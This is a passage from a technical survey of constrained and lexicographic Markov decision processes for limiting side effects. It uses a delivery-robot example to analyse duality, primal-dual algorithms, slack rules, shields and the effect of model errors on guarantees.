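which is the penalised score plus the constant λd. Let D(λ) be its largest value over all policies. For a feasible policy and λ ≥ 0 the subtracted term is zero or negative, so V_r(π) ≤ L(π, λ) ≤ D(λ). Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on what any feasible policy can achieve, and the dual problem is to find the lowest such bound. In the example, D(λ) is the larger of −10 − λ and −16, plus 0.2λ.

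| λ | Route with the highest score | Upper bound D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | short | −10 |
| 3 | short | −12.4 |
| 6 | tie | −14.8 |
| 10 | long | −14 |

These bounds are useful even at the wrong λ. A designer who has settled on the long route and tried only λ = 10 already knows that the best feasible policy is at most 16 − 14 = 2 minutes faster. (The true figure is 1.2.)

The lowest bound is −14.8, at λ* = 6, which equals the value that the linear program gave. The duality gap, which is the difference between these two values, is therefore zero. Paternain and colleagues prove that this holds for CMDPs in general, including those with continuous states and actions, even though value is not a concave function of the policy. They consider how V*(d), the best task value at budget d, changes with d. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets gives the occupancy measure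 of some policy. That policy's harm is at most the average of the two budgets, and its task value is the average of the two best values. V* is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

A concave curve lies on or below its tangent. If λ* is the slope of the tangent at d, then for every other budget d′

V*(d′) ≤ V*(d) + λ*(d′ − d).

Any policy π is feasible for the budget d′ = V_c(π), so V_r(π) − λ*[V_c(π) − d] ≤ V*(d). The left-hand side is L(π, λ*), and this holds for every π, so D(λ*) ≤ V*(d). D(λ*) is also at least V*(d), so the two are equal.

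The proof requires a tangent that is not vertical, which Slater's condition ensures by requiring a policy that stays strictly below the budget. In a finite MDP with one budget, V* consists of finitely many straight pieces, so the slope is finite for any budget that some policy can meet. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* also shows that, under suitable conditions, there is no gap between the primal and dual linear programs for undiscounted total costs. The result depends on averaging policies. If the robot may not randomize, its best feasible value is −16 while the dual bound stays at −14.8, a gap of 1.2 minutes. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows by example that a gap can also open when the transition probabilities are known only to lie in a range.

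Since λ* is the slope of V*, it is the delivery time added per unit cut from the budget. Cutting d from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 minutes per delivery, and raising it to 0.3 saves as much. λ* stays at 6 until d reaches 1, where the robot can take the short route every time and a larger budget saves no more time. If there were also a route that took 12 minutes and caused 0.5 units of harm, λ* would be 8 minutes per soiling for budgets below 0.5 and 4 for budgets between 0.5 and 1. λ* is often the most useful number in the solution, because the owner can see from it how much delivery time the chosen budget implies a clean rug is worth.

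Paternain and colleagues tested the theory in a gridworld much like the delivery example. The short path to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, a longer one crosses a safe bridge, and the agent must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The duality gap fell to effectively zero when they solved the penalised problem exactly at every step. It shrank more slowly when they made only a single approximate improvement per step. The gap grew when they made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share action probabilities, and with the coarsest policies the agent failed to learn the task.

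They also bound that last effect. If the available policies can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state (summed over actions), the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most (B₀ + λB)ε/(1−γ). Here B₀ and B are the largest reward and harm per step, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With B₀ = B = 1, λ = 6, γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.005, the shortfall is at most 0.7.

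### How large the price can be

The Slater constant ζ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the budget. It gives a bound on λ* before anyone solves the problem. Because D(λ*) is at least the Lagrangian of the safest policy,

V*(d) ≥ V_r(π_safe) + λ*ζ, and so λ* ≤ [V*(d) − V_r(π_safe)] / ζ.

In the example ζ = 0.2 and the bound is (16 − 14.8)/0.2 = 6, which is exact. But computing it requires V*(d), which the designer doesn't know yet. Task values here lie between −20 and 0, so the designer can use the cruder bound 1/[ζ(1−γ)] = 20/0.2 = 100 without solving the problem first. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, use twice this value, 200, as a ceiling on the multiplier in their algorithm. The bound 2/φ in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*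 is also 200 once we account for the margin φ being measured on rescaled occupancies.

A tight budget makes the bound very loose in this example. At d = 0.01, the bound is 2,000, although λ* is still 6. But λ* itself can be large in other cases. With the earlier 11-minute route, which soils the rug in 1% of runs, and a budget of 0.005, λ* is 500, because allowing a tiny amount of harm saves almost all the time that can be saved.

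### The primal-dual algorithm

A designer can solve the constrained problem with a good solver for ordinary MDPs by adjusting λ automatically. The policy is the primal variable and λ is the dual variable. The steps below follow the version by Liu and colleagues, adapted to a cost with an upper limit.

1. Start with λ₀ = 0, a step size η and a ceiling U.
2. Solve the ordinary MDP with reward r − λₖc to get a policy πₖ.
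3. Compute its excess harm, gₖ = V_c(πₖ) − d.
4. Set λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + ηgₖ, moved back to 0 or U if it falls outside that range.
5. Repeat K times from step 2, then return the mixture: before each run, pick one of the K policies at random and follow it throughout.

With d = 0.2 and η = 1, the robot takes the short route for the first eight rounds, and each round raises λ by 0.8, up to 6.4. The long route then scores higher, and each round on it lowers λ by 0.2. From the twelfth round on, λ cycles through 5.8, 6.6, 6.4, 6.2 and 6.0. The robot takes the short route only at 5.8, since the tie at 6.0 is broken in favour of the long route. It therefore takes the short route in one round out of five, which is the right proportion. After 100 rounds the mixture contains 26 short routes, so its expected harm is 0.26. After 1,000 rounds it contains 206, for an expected harm of 0.206.

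Two short calculations show why the mixture works. As long as λ stays below U, step 4 raises it by at least ηgₖ, so the gₖ add up to at most λ_K/η, and the mixture exceeds the budget by at most

λ_K / (ηK).

With K = 100 this is 6/100 = 0.06, which matches the example. For the task, πₖ maximises the Lagrangian at λₖ, so V_r(πₖ) ≥ V*(d) + λₖgₖ. Squaring the update gives λₖ₊₁² ≤ λₖ² + 2ηλₖgₖ + η²gₖ². Adding this up over all rounds shows that the average of λₖgₖ is at least −ηG²/2, where G is the largest size of any gₖ. The mixture's task value is therefore at least

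V*(d) − ηG²/2.

Reducing η improves the task bound but worsens the budget bound. If η shrinks in proportion to 1/√K and λ stays bounded, both errors shrink at the same rate, so halving them takes four times as many rounds. To avoid exceeding the budget at all, Liu and colleagues run the algorithm with a slightly tighter one, which reduces task value more when ζ is small. In the example, running 100 rounds with a budget of 0.13 keeps the mixture's harm below 0.2.

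None of this applies to the last policy. After any number of rounds, π_K₋₁ is either the short route, with five times the permitted harm, or the long route, which wastes 1.2 minutes. Knowing λ* = 6 doesn't help, because the two routes tie at that value and a standard solver returns one of them. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. In the same way, many policies maximise the Lagrangian at λ*, but the right one would also leave λ unchanged.

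This matters because practitioners usually deploy the final policy. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard primal-dual method on a problem with two actions and one constraint, and it kept oscillating. In the experiments in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), such oscillation left the final policy violating its constraint.

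Lu and colleagues also object that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy and that its guarantee holds only on average over the random choice of policy. For a small, known model, one can easily avoid the storage by averaging the occupancy measures of the K policies and computing a single stationary policy from the average. The second objection applies to any policy that meets its budget by randomising, including the optimal one.

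The usual way to make the last policy converge is to reward randomness itself. Lu and colleagues add τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, to the objective. Each λ then has a single best policy, which changes smoothly as λ changes. If the bonus applies only to the robot's choice at the start, the probability of the short route becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp[(λ − 6)/τ]).

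With τ = 0.1, the multiplier settles at about 6.14, where p = 0.2. The last policy is now the right coin.

Such guarantees tend to need more computation. With a single policy update per round, Lu and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε^3.5 updates to reach an error of ε, after solving the first round accurately. Solving every round accurately reduces the total to about 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, these totals are about 3,200 and 100 updates. Earlier methods either had much worse rates, up to 1/ε¹⁰, or mostly assumed that a run can start in any state, which Lu and colleagues do not assume.

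### What a budget gives up

A budget can be impossible to meet. If every road to the destination has puddles and the cleanest route does 0.3 units of harm, no policy satisfies d = 0.2. With one budget, a designer can easily check for this by solving the ordinary MDP that minimises harm and comparing the result with d. In this example, a designer who skips the check will see λ rise by at least 0.1η every round until it reaches its ceiling and stays there. With several budgets that share a discount factor, the check is a linear feasibility problem. Szepesvári cites another result of Feinberg's, that the check becomes NP-hard when there are many constraints with different discount factors.

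The best policy under a budget also depends on where runs start, whereas in an ordinary MDP one policy is optimal from every state. If half of the robot's deliveries begin at a second depot with no rug in the way, expected harm is 0.5p, so the budget of 0.2 allows p = 0.4. The robot can then soil the rug twice as often as before from the original depot, because its deliveries from the second depot do no harm. In Szepesvári's two-state example, the optimal probability of staying in the left-hand state rises from 1/3 to 8/9 as the chance of starting there goes from 0.6 to 0.9. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this dependence to CMDPs violating the independence axiom of expected-utility theory, which strict rankings satisfy.

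For the same reason, a robot that replans on the way can exceed its budget. Suppose the long route passes a second door onto the rug, and the robot solves the problem again there with d = 0.2. It soils the rug in 20% of runs at the start and in a fifth of the remaining 80% at the second door, for a total of 36%. To avoid this, it has to keep to the original plan or replan with only what is left of the budget.

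The limit applies to the average over runs, so a single run can exceed it without violating the guarantee. If the robot flips its coin independently for each of 100 deliveries, it soils the rug 20 times on average, but there is about a 2% chance that it does so 29 or more times.

### Stricter limits

An owner who cares how harm is spread across runs can limit the probability that a run does any harm. The designer adds a flag to the state that records whether harm has occurred, and applies a penalty of 1 when the flag first changes. The expected total penalty is then the probability of harm, and the problem is again a CMDP, with about twice as many states. However, the penalty must be undiscounted, while the task reward is discounted. For runs of at most T steps, adding the step number to the state solves this, but it multiplies the number of states by T.

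With the flag, further soiling does not count once the rug is dirty, so a robot that dirtied it by crossing on the way out has no reason to avoid crossing it again on the way back. A budget on expected harm counts both crossings. An undiscounted budget of 0.2 on the expected number of soilings also caps the probability of any soiling at 0.2 without enlarging the state, but it may be stricter than the owner needs.

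Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at severity. At level q, it is the average harm in the worst fraction q of runs. If H is the total harm in a run,

CVaR_q(H) = min over y of { y + E[max(H − y, 0)] / q }.

Under the policy with p = 0.2, the worst fifth of runs are exactly those that soil the rug, so their average is 1. Requiring an average of at most 0.5 in the worst fifth lowers p to 0.1 and raises the task time to 15.4 minutes. For a fixed y, the limit applies to an ordinary expectation, but H is a total, so the state has to include the harm done so far, and the designer has to try different values of y. The computation can be simpler for long-run rewards. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which maximises CVaR rather than capping it, uses linear programming to find an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state.

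A shield removes dangerous actions before the planner chooses among the rest. Its construction first deletes every action that could do immediate harm, then repeatedly deletes every action that might lead to a state with no actions left, until there are none to delete. The remaining states and actions form an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every remaining state. The construction depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in the probabilities don't make the shield unsafe as long as the model includes every possible transition.

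| Limit | What it guarantees if the model is right | Best p | Minutes | What the model must get right | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm at most 0.2 | Average harm over runs | 0.2 | 14.8 | Transition probabilities | One line in the linear program |
| Probability of harm at most 0.2 | Share of runs with any harm | 0.2 | 14.8 | Transition probabilities | A flag, and often the step number, in the state |
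| Average of the worst fifth at most 0.5 | Severity of the worst runs | 0.1 | 15.4 | Probabilities of rare, harmful runs | Harm so far in the state, and a search over y |
| Shield | No harm in any run | 0 | 16 | Which transitions are possible | Repeated passes over the transitions |

A shield gives the same guarantee as a budget of zero. Harm is never negative, so its expected total can be zero only if harm has probability zero. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent crossing a map with an unsafe region. Under a penalty or a budget above zero, the agent cuts through part of the region, whereas under a budget of zero or a strict ranking it goes around. A zero budget forbids small risks even when they would save a lot of time. It would rule out the 11-minute route, and the robot would take 5 more minutes on every delivery to prevent one soiling per hundred deliveries.

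## Capping the loss of task performance

An owner may know how late a delivery can be without knowing how many dirty rugs to allow. The natural limit is then on the task. The slack, δ, is the largest loss of task value allowed, measured from the best achievable task value, and the planner looks for a policy that

minimises V_c(π) subject to V_r(π) ≥ V_r(π_task) − δ,

where π_task is again the best policy for the task alone. With δ = 2, the delivery robot may take at most 12 minutes on average. This is the simplest case of a lexicographic MDP (LMDP) with slack, in which the planner improves a lower-ranked objective only within the slack granted by the higher ones. The harm comes out as low as the slack permits, which may not be very low.

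### Lexicographic value iteration

Wray and colleagues introduced this form of the LMDP and an algorithm for it, lexicographic value iteration (LVI). Ordinary value iteration finds the best achievable value of every state by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. LVI does this for one objective at a time and removes actions between objectives.

1. Run value iteration on the task reward. This gives V*(s), the best task value achievable from state s, and Q*(s, a), the best achievable after taking action a first.
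2. In every state, keep only the actions whose shortfall g(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a) is at most some number η.
3. Run value iteration on the harm, using only the actions that remain.
4. If there are more objectives, remove actions by the same rule and continue down the list.

To see how η limits the total loss, take any policy π that uses only the remaining actions, and let L(s) be the task value it loses from state s onwards. It loses g(s, π(s)) through its first action and the rest later, so

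L(s) = g(s, π(s)) + γ E[L(s′)].

If L_max is the largest loss from any state, then L_max ≤ η + γL_max, and therefore L_max ≤ η/(1−γ). Setting

η = (1−γ)δ

keeps the loss within δ from every state. Wray and colleagues prove the same bound by expanding the value step by step and adding up the geometric series. They describe it as a worst-case guarantee, in which every state selects an action as far from optimal as its slack allows, and add that a designer can relax it in practice.

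For each objective after the first, LVI measures slack from the best value achievable with the actions that survived the earlier rounds. If only the short route survives the first round, the least harm the robot can do is 1, so a slack of 0.1 on harm permits up to 1.1 soilings. An owner who reads "within 0.1 of the minimum harm" as a promise about the whole building would be misled, because the building has a route with no soilings.

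The ranking of objectives can also depend on the state, as in the four-state example earlier. Wray and colleagues divide the states into groups, each with its own ranking. To guarantee that LVI converges, they must then also assume that the group with the largest error settles first and stays fixed afterwards. They expect this to hold, for example, in problems with a goal, where the values in other groups depend on the values in the group containing the goal. They also prove that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a player, so no group can gain by changing only its own actions. But a group's payoff in that game stops rising once the group is within its slack, so the result adds little to the slack bound.

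LVI was tested on road maps of ten cities, with a car that can drive itself on main roads and a driver who may become tired. It prioritized travel time when the driver was attentive and fatigue when the driver was tired, with a slack of 10 seconds on the expected travel time. In the Boston example, the policy took a more direct route with an attentive driver and a longer one, on roads where the car could drive itself, with a tired driver. LVI took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as value iteration on a weighted sum of travel time and fatigue. For New York, with 3,608 states, LVI took about four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and under nine minutes on a graphics processor.

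### Why the local rule is too strict

With γ = 0.95 and δ = 6, the rule sets η = 0.3. The long route takes 6 minutes longer than the short one, and the whole difference counts at the start, where the robot chooses its route. That shortfall of 6 is twenty times the limit, so LVI removes the long route even though its total loss is exactly what the owner allowed. Keeping the long route requires η = 6, which means δ = 6/0.05 = 120. A slack of 120 guarantees nothing, because a robot that stands still forever loses only 10.

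The rule can also allow a much worse policy. If the robot waits for a minute at the start and then takes the short route, its task value is −1 + 0.95 × (−10) = −10.5, a shortfall of 0.5. With δ = 10, η is 0.5, so waiting passes the test, while the long route still fails. LVI then chooses waiting over the short route because waiting does no harm. The same happens every minute, so the robot never leaves. Its loss is exactly 10, the most the bound allows. The long route, which LVI rules out, would have delivered the box for a loss of 6.

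The occupancy measure shows where the strictness comes from. Applying the equation for L(s) repeatedly gives

V_r(π_task) − V_r(π) = Σ g(s, a) x(s, a),

so the total loss is the sum of the shortfalls, weighted by how often the policy incurs them. The weights x(s, a) add up to 1/(1−γ) = 20. The local rule has to allow for a policy that incurs the largest permitted shortfall at every step of an endless run, which is what the waiting robot does. The long route incurs its shortfall once.

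The rule therefore suits tasks in which small losses recur forever, such as patrolling with a robot that loses 0.3 minutes at every step by driving more gently. It works poorly for tasks with a few choices that each lose a lot. A designer who knows that no run can contain more than m choices with a shortfall can safely use η = δ/m instead. If there is only one such choice and waiting is removed from the model, η = δ = 6 allows the long route.

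### Slack over the whole run

Miura and colleagues report that *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences* (Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) found that the local rule can give results arbitrarily worse than the optimum. In the delivery example with δ = 6, the local rule leaves the robot on the short route when it could have avoided the rug altogether. LVI would still choose the short route if soiling the rug did 1,000 units of harm instead of 1, because it removes actions regardless of their harm. The gap between its harm and the lowest harm within the slack therefore has no upper limit.

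Their remedy applies the slack once, to the expected total from the start, and solves a series of constrained MDPs:

1. Find the best task value, with no constraint.
2. Minimise harm, subject to a task value within δ of that.
3. For a third objective, keep the task constraint, add one that holds harm within its own slack of the minimum just found, and optimise again.

Each step solves the linear program from the previous section with different constraints, and the optimum may require a randomised policy. Finding the best deterministic policy is again NP-hard. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected reward is −16 + 6p. With a slack of δ = 3, this must be at least −13, so the robot takes the short route with probability 1/2 and soils the rug 0.5 times on average. For a slack δ of up to 6, it soils the rug 1 − δ/6 times on average.

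| Slack δ | Local limit η | Policy under the local rule | Soilings | Minutes lost | Policy with slack over the whole run | Soilings | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | short route | 1 | 0 | fair coin | 0.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.3 | short route | 1 | 0 | long route | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | stand still | 0 | 10 | long route | 0 | 6 |
| 120 | 6 | long route | 0 | 6 | long route | 0 | 6 |

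The table is for a planner that breaks ties in harm by choosing the higher task value. Without this rule, the long route and standing still would be equally good in the last row, and also for the policy in the last two columns at δ = 10.

A slack over the whole run gives the same policies as a budget on harm. A slack of 3 corresponds to d = 0.5, and a slack of 4.8 to d = 0.2. Time also trades against harm at the same rate, with each extra minute of slack preventing 1/6 of a soiling. Like the budget, the slack has the weakness of limiting only an average over runs. Under the fair coin, half of the runs take the long route and lose 6 minutes, twice the slack of 3.

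The local rule has the advantage that its bound holds from every state, so the robot can replan anywhere and remain within δ of the best it could do from there. By contrast, a slack of δ over the whole run can be exceeded if the robot replans halfway and allows itself another δ.

### Finding optimal policies by search

Miura and colleagues study the whole-run version for stochastic shortest path problems, in which costs are undiscounted and a run ends at a goal. The local conversion does not help there because γ = 1 makes η = 0. They call a policy proper if it reaches the goal from every state with probability 1. They prove that a proper optimal policy exists if at least one proper policy exists and every improper policy has infinite cost on the first objective from the starting state.

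The proof adds one objective at a time. The best policy for the objectives so far satisfies all their limits, so the next problem has a feasible policy and its linear program has a solution. An improper policy can't be that solution because its infinite task cost would exceed any slack.

The second assumption applies only to the first objective. This is useful for side effects because a robot that stands still forever does no harm, and the theorem has to allow such loops. Without discounting, standing still takes infinitely long, so no finite slack permits it. With γ = 0.95, its discounted time is 20, compared with 19.98 for a detour ten times as long as the short route. With a discounted slack, a very late delivery is therefore barely distinguishable from none.

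The theorem also shows an advantage of slack over a budget. The best policy for the task always satisfies the slack, whereas a budget can be impossible to meet. Miura and colleagues recommend slack when the designer has no clear limit in mind.

Pineda and colleagues solved their constrained problems with linear programs over the full set of states. Miura and colleagues instead use I-dual, the search described in the previous section, and reuse work from one objective to the next. They first solve for the task objective alone with a standard search algorithm, either LAO* or LRTDP. As it explores, the algorithm also updates lower bounds on the other costs, which later help I-dual ignore unpromising states. These bounds require nonnegative costs. The first search is accurate only to within a small ε, so the later problems may leave that much slack unused.

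They tested the method on three kinds of problem: a racing car that should finish quickly, change speed rarely and avoid unsafe places; a search for a survivor that trades time against fuel; and a hybrid car that chooses its route and when to run its engine. As they increased the slack in the search problem, LVI jumped from one trade-off to another, while the optimal randomised policies gave finer compromises. The results for the hybrid car were similar. On one racetrack, LVI failed to give up any time for the other objectives, but its results on those objectives were not much worse. On the other two tracks, the two methods reached similar values, though LVI fluctuated more.

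The comparison used the same number for LVI's local slack as for the whole-run slack. This limit is looser than the strict rule's and carries no guarantee. The comparison therefore shows that optimal policies use slack more smoothly than a relaxed version of LVI, but it doesn't measure how much the strict rule loses. The delivery example suggests that loss could be far larger.

Planning times depended on how much of the problem the search could skip. The table gives these times in seconds, for a slack of 0.1 on the racetracks and 1 minute on the road map.

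| Problem | States in the full model | Linear programs | I-dual alone | I-dual after LAO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack "blank" | 74,636 | 361.8 | 22.6 | 26.4 |
| Racetrack "sym" | 61,862 | 57.9 | 378.7 | 45.2 |
| Racetrack "track1" | 14,270 | 54.2 | 160.0 | 53.0 |
| Hybrid car, Amherst to Northampton | 34,777 | 195.4 | 82.7 | 67.6 |

On the third track, the search had to visit about half the states, so it gained almost nothing. It did much better on the larger search-and-rescue problems, which had about 88 million states. The linear programs solved none of the 30 instances within an hour and 2 GB of memory. In one setting, running I-dual after LRTDP solved 28 of them and generated about 3,300 states on average.

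### Slack when the agent learns or works with others

Learning makes slack harder to enforce. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, examine methods that set an absolute threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, instead of a slack, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest possible time. These methods adapt Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, assuming that the agent takes the best actions afterwards. They treat all values beyond the threshold as equally good and use the next objective to choose among the actions that meet it.

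Whether an action is good enough depends on what has already happened. Suppose a robot passes two doors, can take a 3-minute detour at each to avoid damaging a rug, and has 3 minutes to spare in total. At the second door, it has time for the detour only if it went straight through the first. The state at the second door is the same in both cases, so no single value for that state is right. Tercan and Prabhu note that the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of its successors, does not hold for such problems. Q-learning therefore loses its convergence guarantee.

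Vamplew and others had already found that thresholded Q-learning does badly when rewards arrive before the end of a run, because it can't account for the rewards the agent has already received. Tercan and Prabhu identify another class of failures, in which the first objective is to reach a goal and the others concern the quality of the path taken. This class includes the delivery robot and most of the examples in the side-effects literature. Their alternative is to adjust the policy directly to improve the most important unmet objective while protecting those above it. They show that this works on cases where thresholded Q-learning fails, but claim only that it has the potential to resolve the theoretical problems.

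Tercan and Prabhu also say that the slacks needed for the proof by Wray and colleagues are generally too tight to express what users want. They report that Pineda and colleagues found LVI can still be useful if the designer ignores the conversion from δ to η, although the guarantee then no longer holds.

Slack can also apply to several agents. Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, consider robots whose tasks are independent but whose combined actions do harm, as when robots in neighbouring rooms push boxes over noisy floors at the same time. Each robot has a slack on its own task, removes actions by the local rule, and then coordinates with its neighbours to choose among the rest. Since no robot affects another's task, the single-agent bound applies to each of them if they have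 learned their task values accurately.

In a test with six robots pushing boxes, this removed about 60% of the side effects while task values stayed at or above 90% of the original. In a second test, where robots painted walls and had to avoid crowding narrow corridors, they lost less than 5% of their task value even when the slack was above 40%. Choudhury and colleagues attribute the unused slack in the box-pushing test to the conservative local rule. However, an easy problem would also leave slack unused. Seven robots on larger grids used 36% of their slack, compared with 3% to 7% for teams of four to six.

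### Choosing the slack

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gives a short algorithm for finding how much slack the robot needs to avoid side effects completely.

1. Find the best task value from the start.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect.
3. If the agent can still complete the task, find the best task value again and return the difference between the two.
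4. If it can't, return ∞.

In the example, the two values are −10 and −16, so the minimum slack is 6. The second value is the best that any policy can achieve without side effects, so a smaller slack rules out all such policies, while the minimum slack allows the best of them.

The algorithm must be given a list of which actions have side effects in which states. The side effects must follow immediately from an action, and the planner has to solve both problems exactly. In their later paper, Saisubramanian and colleagues also restrict the method to side effects that always occur when the agent takes the action. If an action does harm only occasionally, disabling it can greatly reduce task performance. Suppose the building again has an 11-minute route that soils the rug in 1% of runs. The algorithm still returns a slack of 6 minutes, although the first minute prevents 99 soilings in every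 hundred deliveries and the next five prevent only one more.

Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their planner uses all the slack it has if doing so reduces side effects at all. In one of their examples, doubling the slack from 25% to 50% of the best task value reduces the penalty by only three units. The owner would do better to compute the lowest harm for several values of δ and choose the one beyond which more slack reduces harm only slightly.

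The slack that the algorithm recommends is correct as a limit on loss over the whole run, but it is too small for the local rule. Both papers limit each action's shortfall to η = (1−γ)δ, so a slack of 6 becomes 0.3 and bars the long route. This happens in any task that ends at a goal, unless side effects can be avoided without losing reward. By the formula for the total loss, a policy that loses at least δ has an occupancy-weighted average shortfall of at least (1−γ)δ. That average includes the steps after the goal, where the shortfall is zero, so some earlier shortfall must exceed the limit. At the recommended slack, the local rule therefore bars every policy that reaches the goal without side effects.

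Saisubramanian and colleagues solved their test problems with a lexicographic variant of LAO* but don't state which form of slack it enforced. They varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the algorithm's value, on 15 × 15 grids where the side effects were avoidable. The agents had first learned about side effects from up to 7,000 human responses or 100 runs of exploration. In the box-pushing problems, the average penalty for side effects tended to fall as the slack grew, while the average task cost hardly changed. More slack made no difference with some kinds of feedback, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent had learned little from them.

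The small change in task cost is encouraging but is weak evidence about harder trade-offs. In most of Saisubramanian and colleagues' problems, the minimum slack was within 15% of the expected task cost, whereas the delivery robot needs 60%. When side effects were unavoidable and the algorithm returned ∞, they set the slack to 15% of the expected task cost, based on the avoidable cases. In theory, the results also depend on whether the planner can randomise. With 40% of the minimum slack, a robot that can randomise reduces its expected soilings from 1 to 0.6, but one restricted to deterministic policies still soils the rug every time, even with 99%.

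### Whether earlier methods had no guarantee

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* claims that existing approaches to side effects do not guarantee bounded performance on the agent's task. The later paper repeats the claim in a table that lists seven earlier methods, including relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, as lacking this guarantee and only the slack method as having it.

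The claim seems fair if it means a limit that the user sets beforehand in units of the task, but too strong if it means that no bound exists. As shown earlier, an exactly solved penalty method loses at most λ times the side-effect cost it avoids, and so at most λV_c(π_task). An owner who wants to lose at most 3 minutes can set λ = 3, since the short route does one unit of harm. The same argument covers a measured penalty that depends only on the state and action. If that penalty is at most 1 per step, as in relative reachability, its discounted total is at most 20, and λ = δ/20 keeps the loss within δ.

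These weights are very conservative, though. With λ = 3, the robot still soils the rug on every delivery, while with a whole-run slack of 3 it does so half as often. Constrained MDPs could also cap the task loss, long before 2020, by placing the constraint on the task value, but the table includes only methods designed for side effects.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their method with a modified version of relative reachability, using a weight of 0.8. The modified version did poorly with a learned model of the side effects. With a perfect model it did much better, sometimes about as well as an agent that knew all the side effects and avoided them, so much of its poor performance came from errors in the learned model.

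A better argument for slack is that it limits the loss of task performance even when the agent makes those errors. If the agent wrongly learns that the short route does 100 units of harm, a penalty method with λ = 3 will accept a detour of up to 300 minutes to avoid it. A planner with a slack of 3 minutes over the whole run still loses at most 3 minutes, because the limit depends only on the task reward and the transition probabilities. Saisubramanian and colleagues assume that the agent's model is correct about both, since designers test it thoroughly for the task. If the model is wrong about either, the actual loss can exceed the slack.

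## Allowing for errors in the transition model

The bounds so far hold in the agent's model. A guarantee about real deliveries needs a limit on the errors in the transition probabilities, and a way to turn that limit into one on the errors in V_r and V_c.

### From wrong probabilities to wrong values

Let P̂ be the model's transition probabilities and P the real ones. Suppose that for every state and action

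Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over next states s′. For example, a model that puts the chance of slipping at 3% when it is really 3.5% has an error of 0.01, because the chance of not slipping is off by half a percentage point too. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, make this assumption with a separate ε for each state and action.

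For a fixed policy, let V(s) and V̂(s) be the expected harm still to come from state s in the world and in the model. The harm done immediately is the same in both, so

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

(The probabilities are those for the policy's action in s.) The first term is the error from the current step, and the second is the same difference one step later. Applying the equation repeatedly gives

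real V_c − planned V_c = γ Σ x̂(s, a) Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′),

where x̂ is the policy's occupancy measure in the model.

If the harm per step lies between 0 and 1, V(s′) lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). At most ε/2 of the probability is in the wrong place, so the inner sum is at most ε/(2(1−γ)) in size. The weights x̂ add up to 1/(1−γ), and the total error is therefore at most

γε / (2(1−γ)²).

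This result is usually called the simulation lemma. It also applies to delivery time, since the robot loses one unit of reward per minute. With ε = 0.01, a value can be off by 1.9 out of a possible 20 at γ = 0.95, and by 49.5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99.

The error grows with the square of the horizon because a longer horizon gives the robot more steps at which something can go wrong and makes the consequences last longer. Suppose a robot never gets stuck on the rug in the model, but in reality has a 0.5% chance per minute of getting stuck there, after which it does one unit of harm every minute. Its predicted harm is 0. Its real harm is 1.7 at γ = 0.95 and 33 at γ = 0.99, so the bound is not far off in this case.

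This bound is very loose for the delivery robot. The robot is under way for at most 16 discounted minutes, and if a run can soil the rug only once, the harm still to come never exceeds about 1.3, which is one soiling as seen from beside the rug when the rug is five steps from the start. The equation then limits the error to 0.95 × 0.005 × 16 × 1.3 ≈ 0.1 soilings instead of 1.9. A robot that gets stuck can lose up to 20 minutes, so the error in time is at most 0.95 × 0.005 × 16 × 20 ≈ 1.5 minutes.

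In the equation, an error has more effect in states that the policy visits often, and no effect where the possible next states are equally good. For example, a wrong prediction about which side of an empty corridor the robot will end up on doesn't weaken the guarantee.

Designers sometimes introduce errors into the model on purpose. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, study planners that save time by ignoring some outcomes and replan if one of them occurs. The side effect to avoid is having to replan somewhere dangerous. In their example, a robot on a pavement slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Leaving out the slide at high speed gives ε = 0.2. With γ = 0.95, the general bound is then 38, almost twice the largest possible value.

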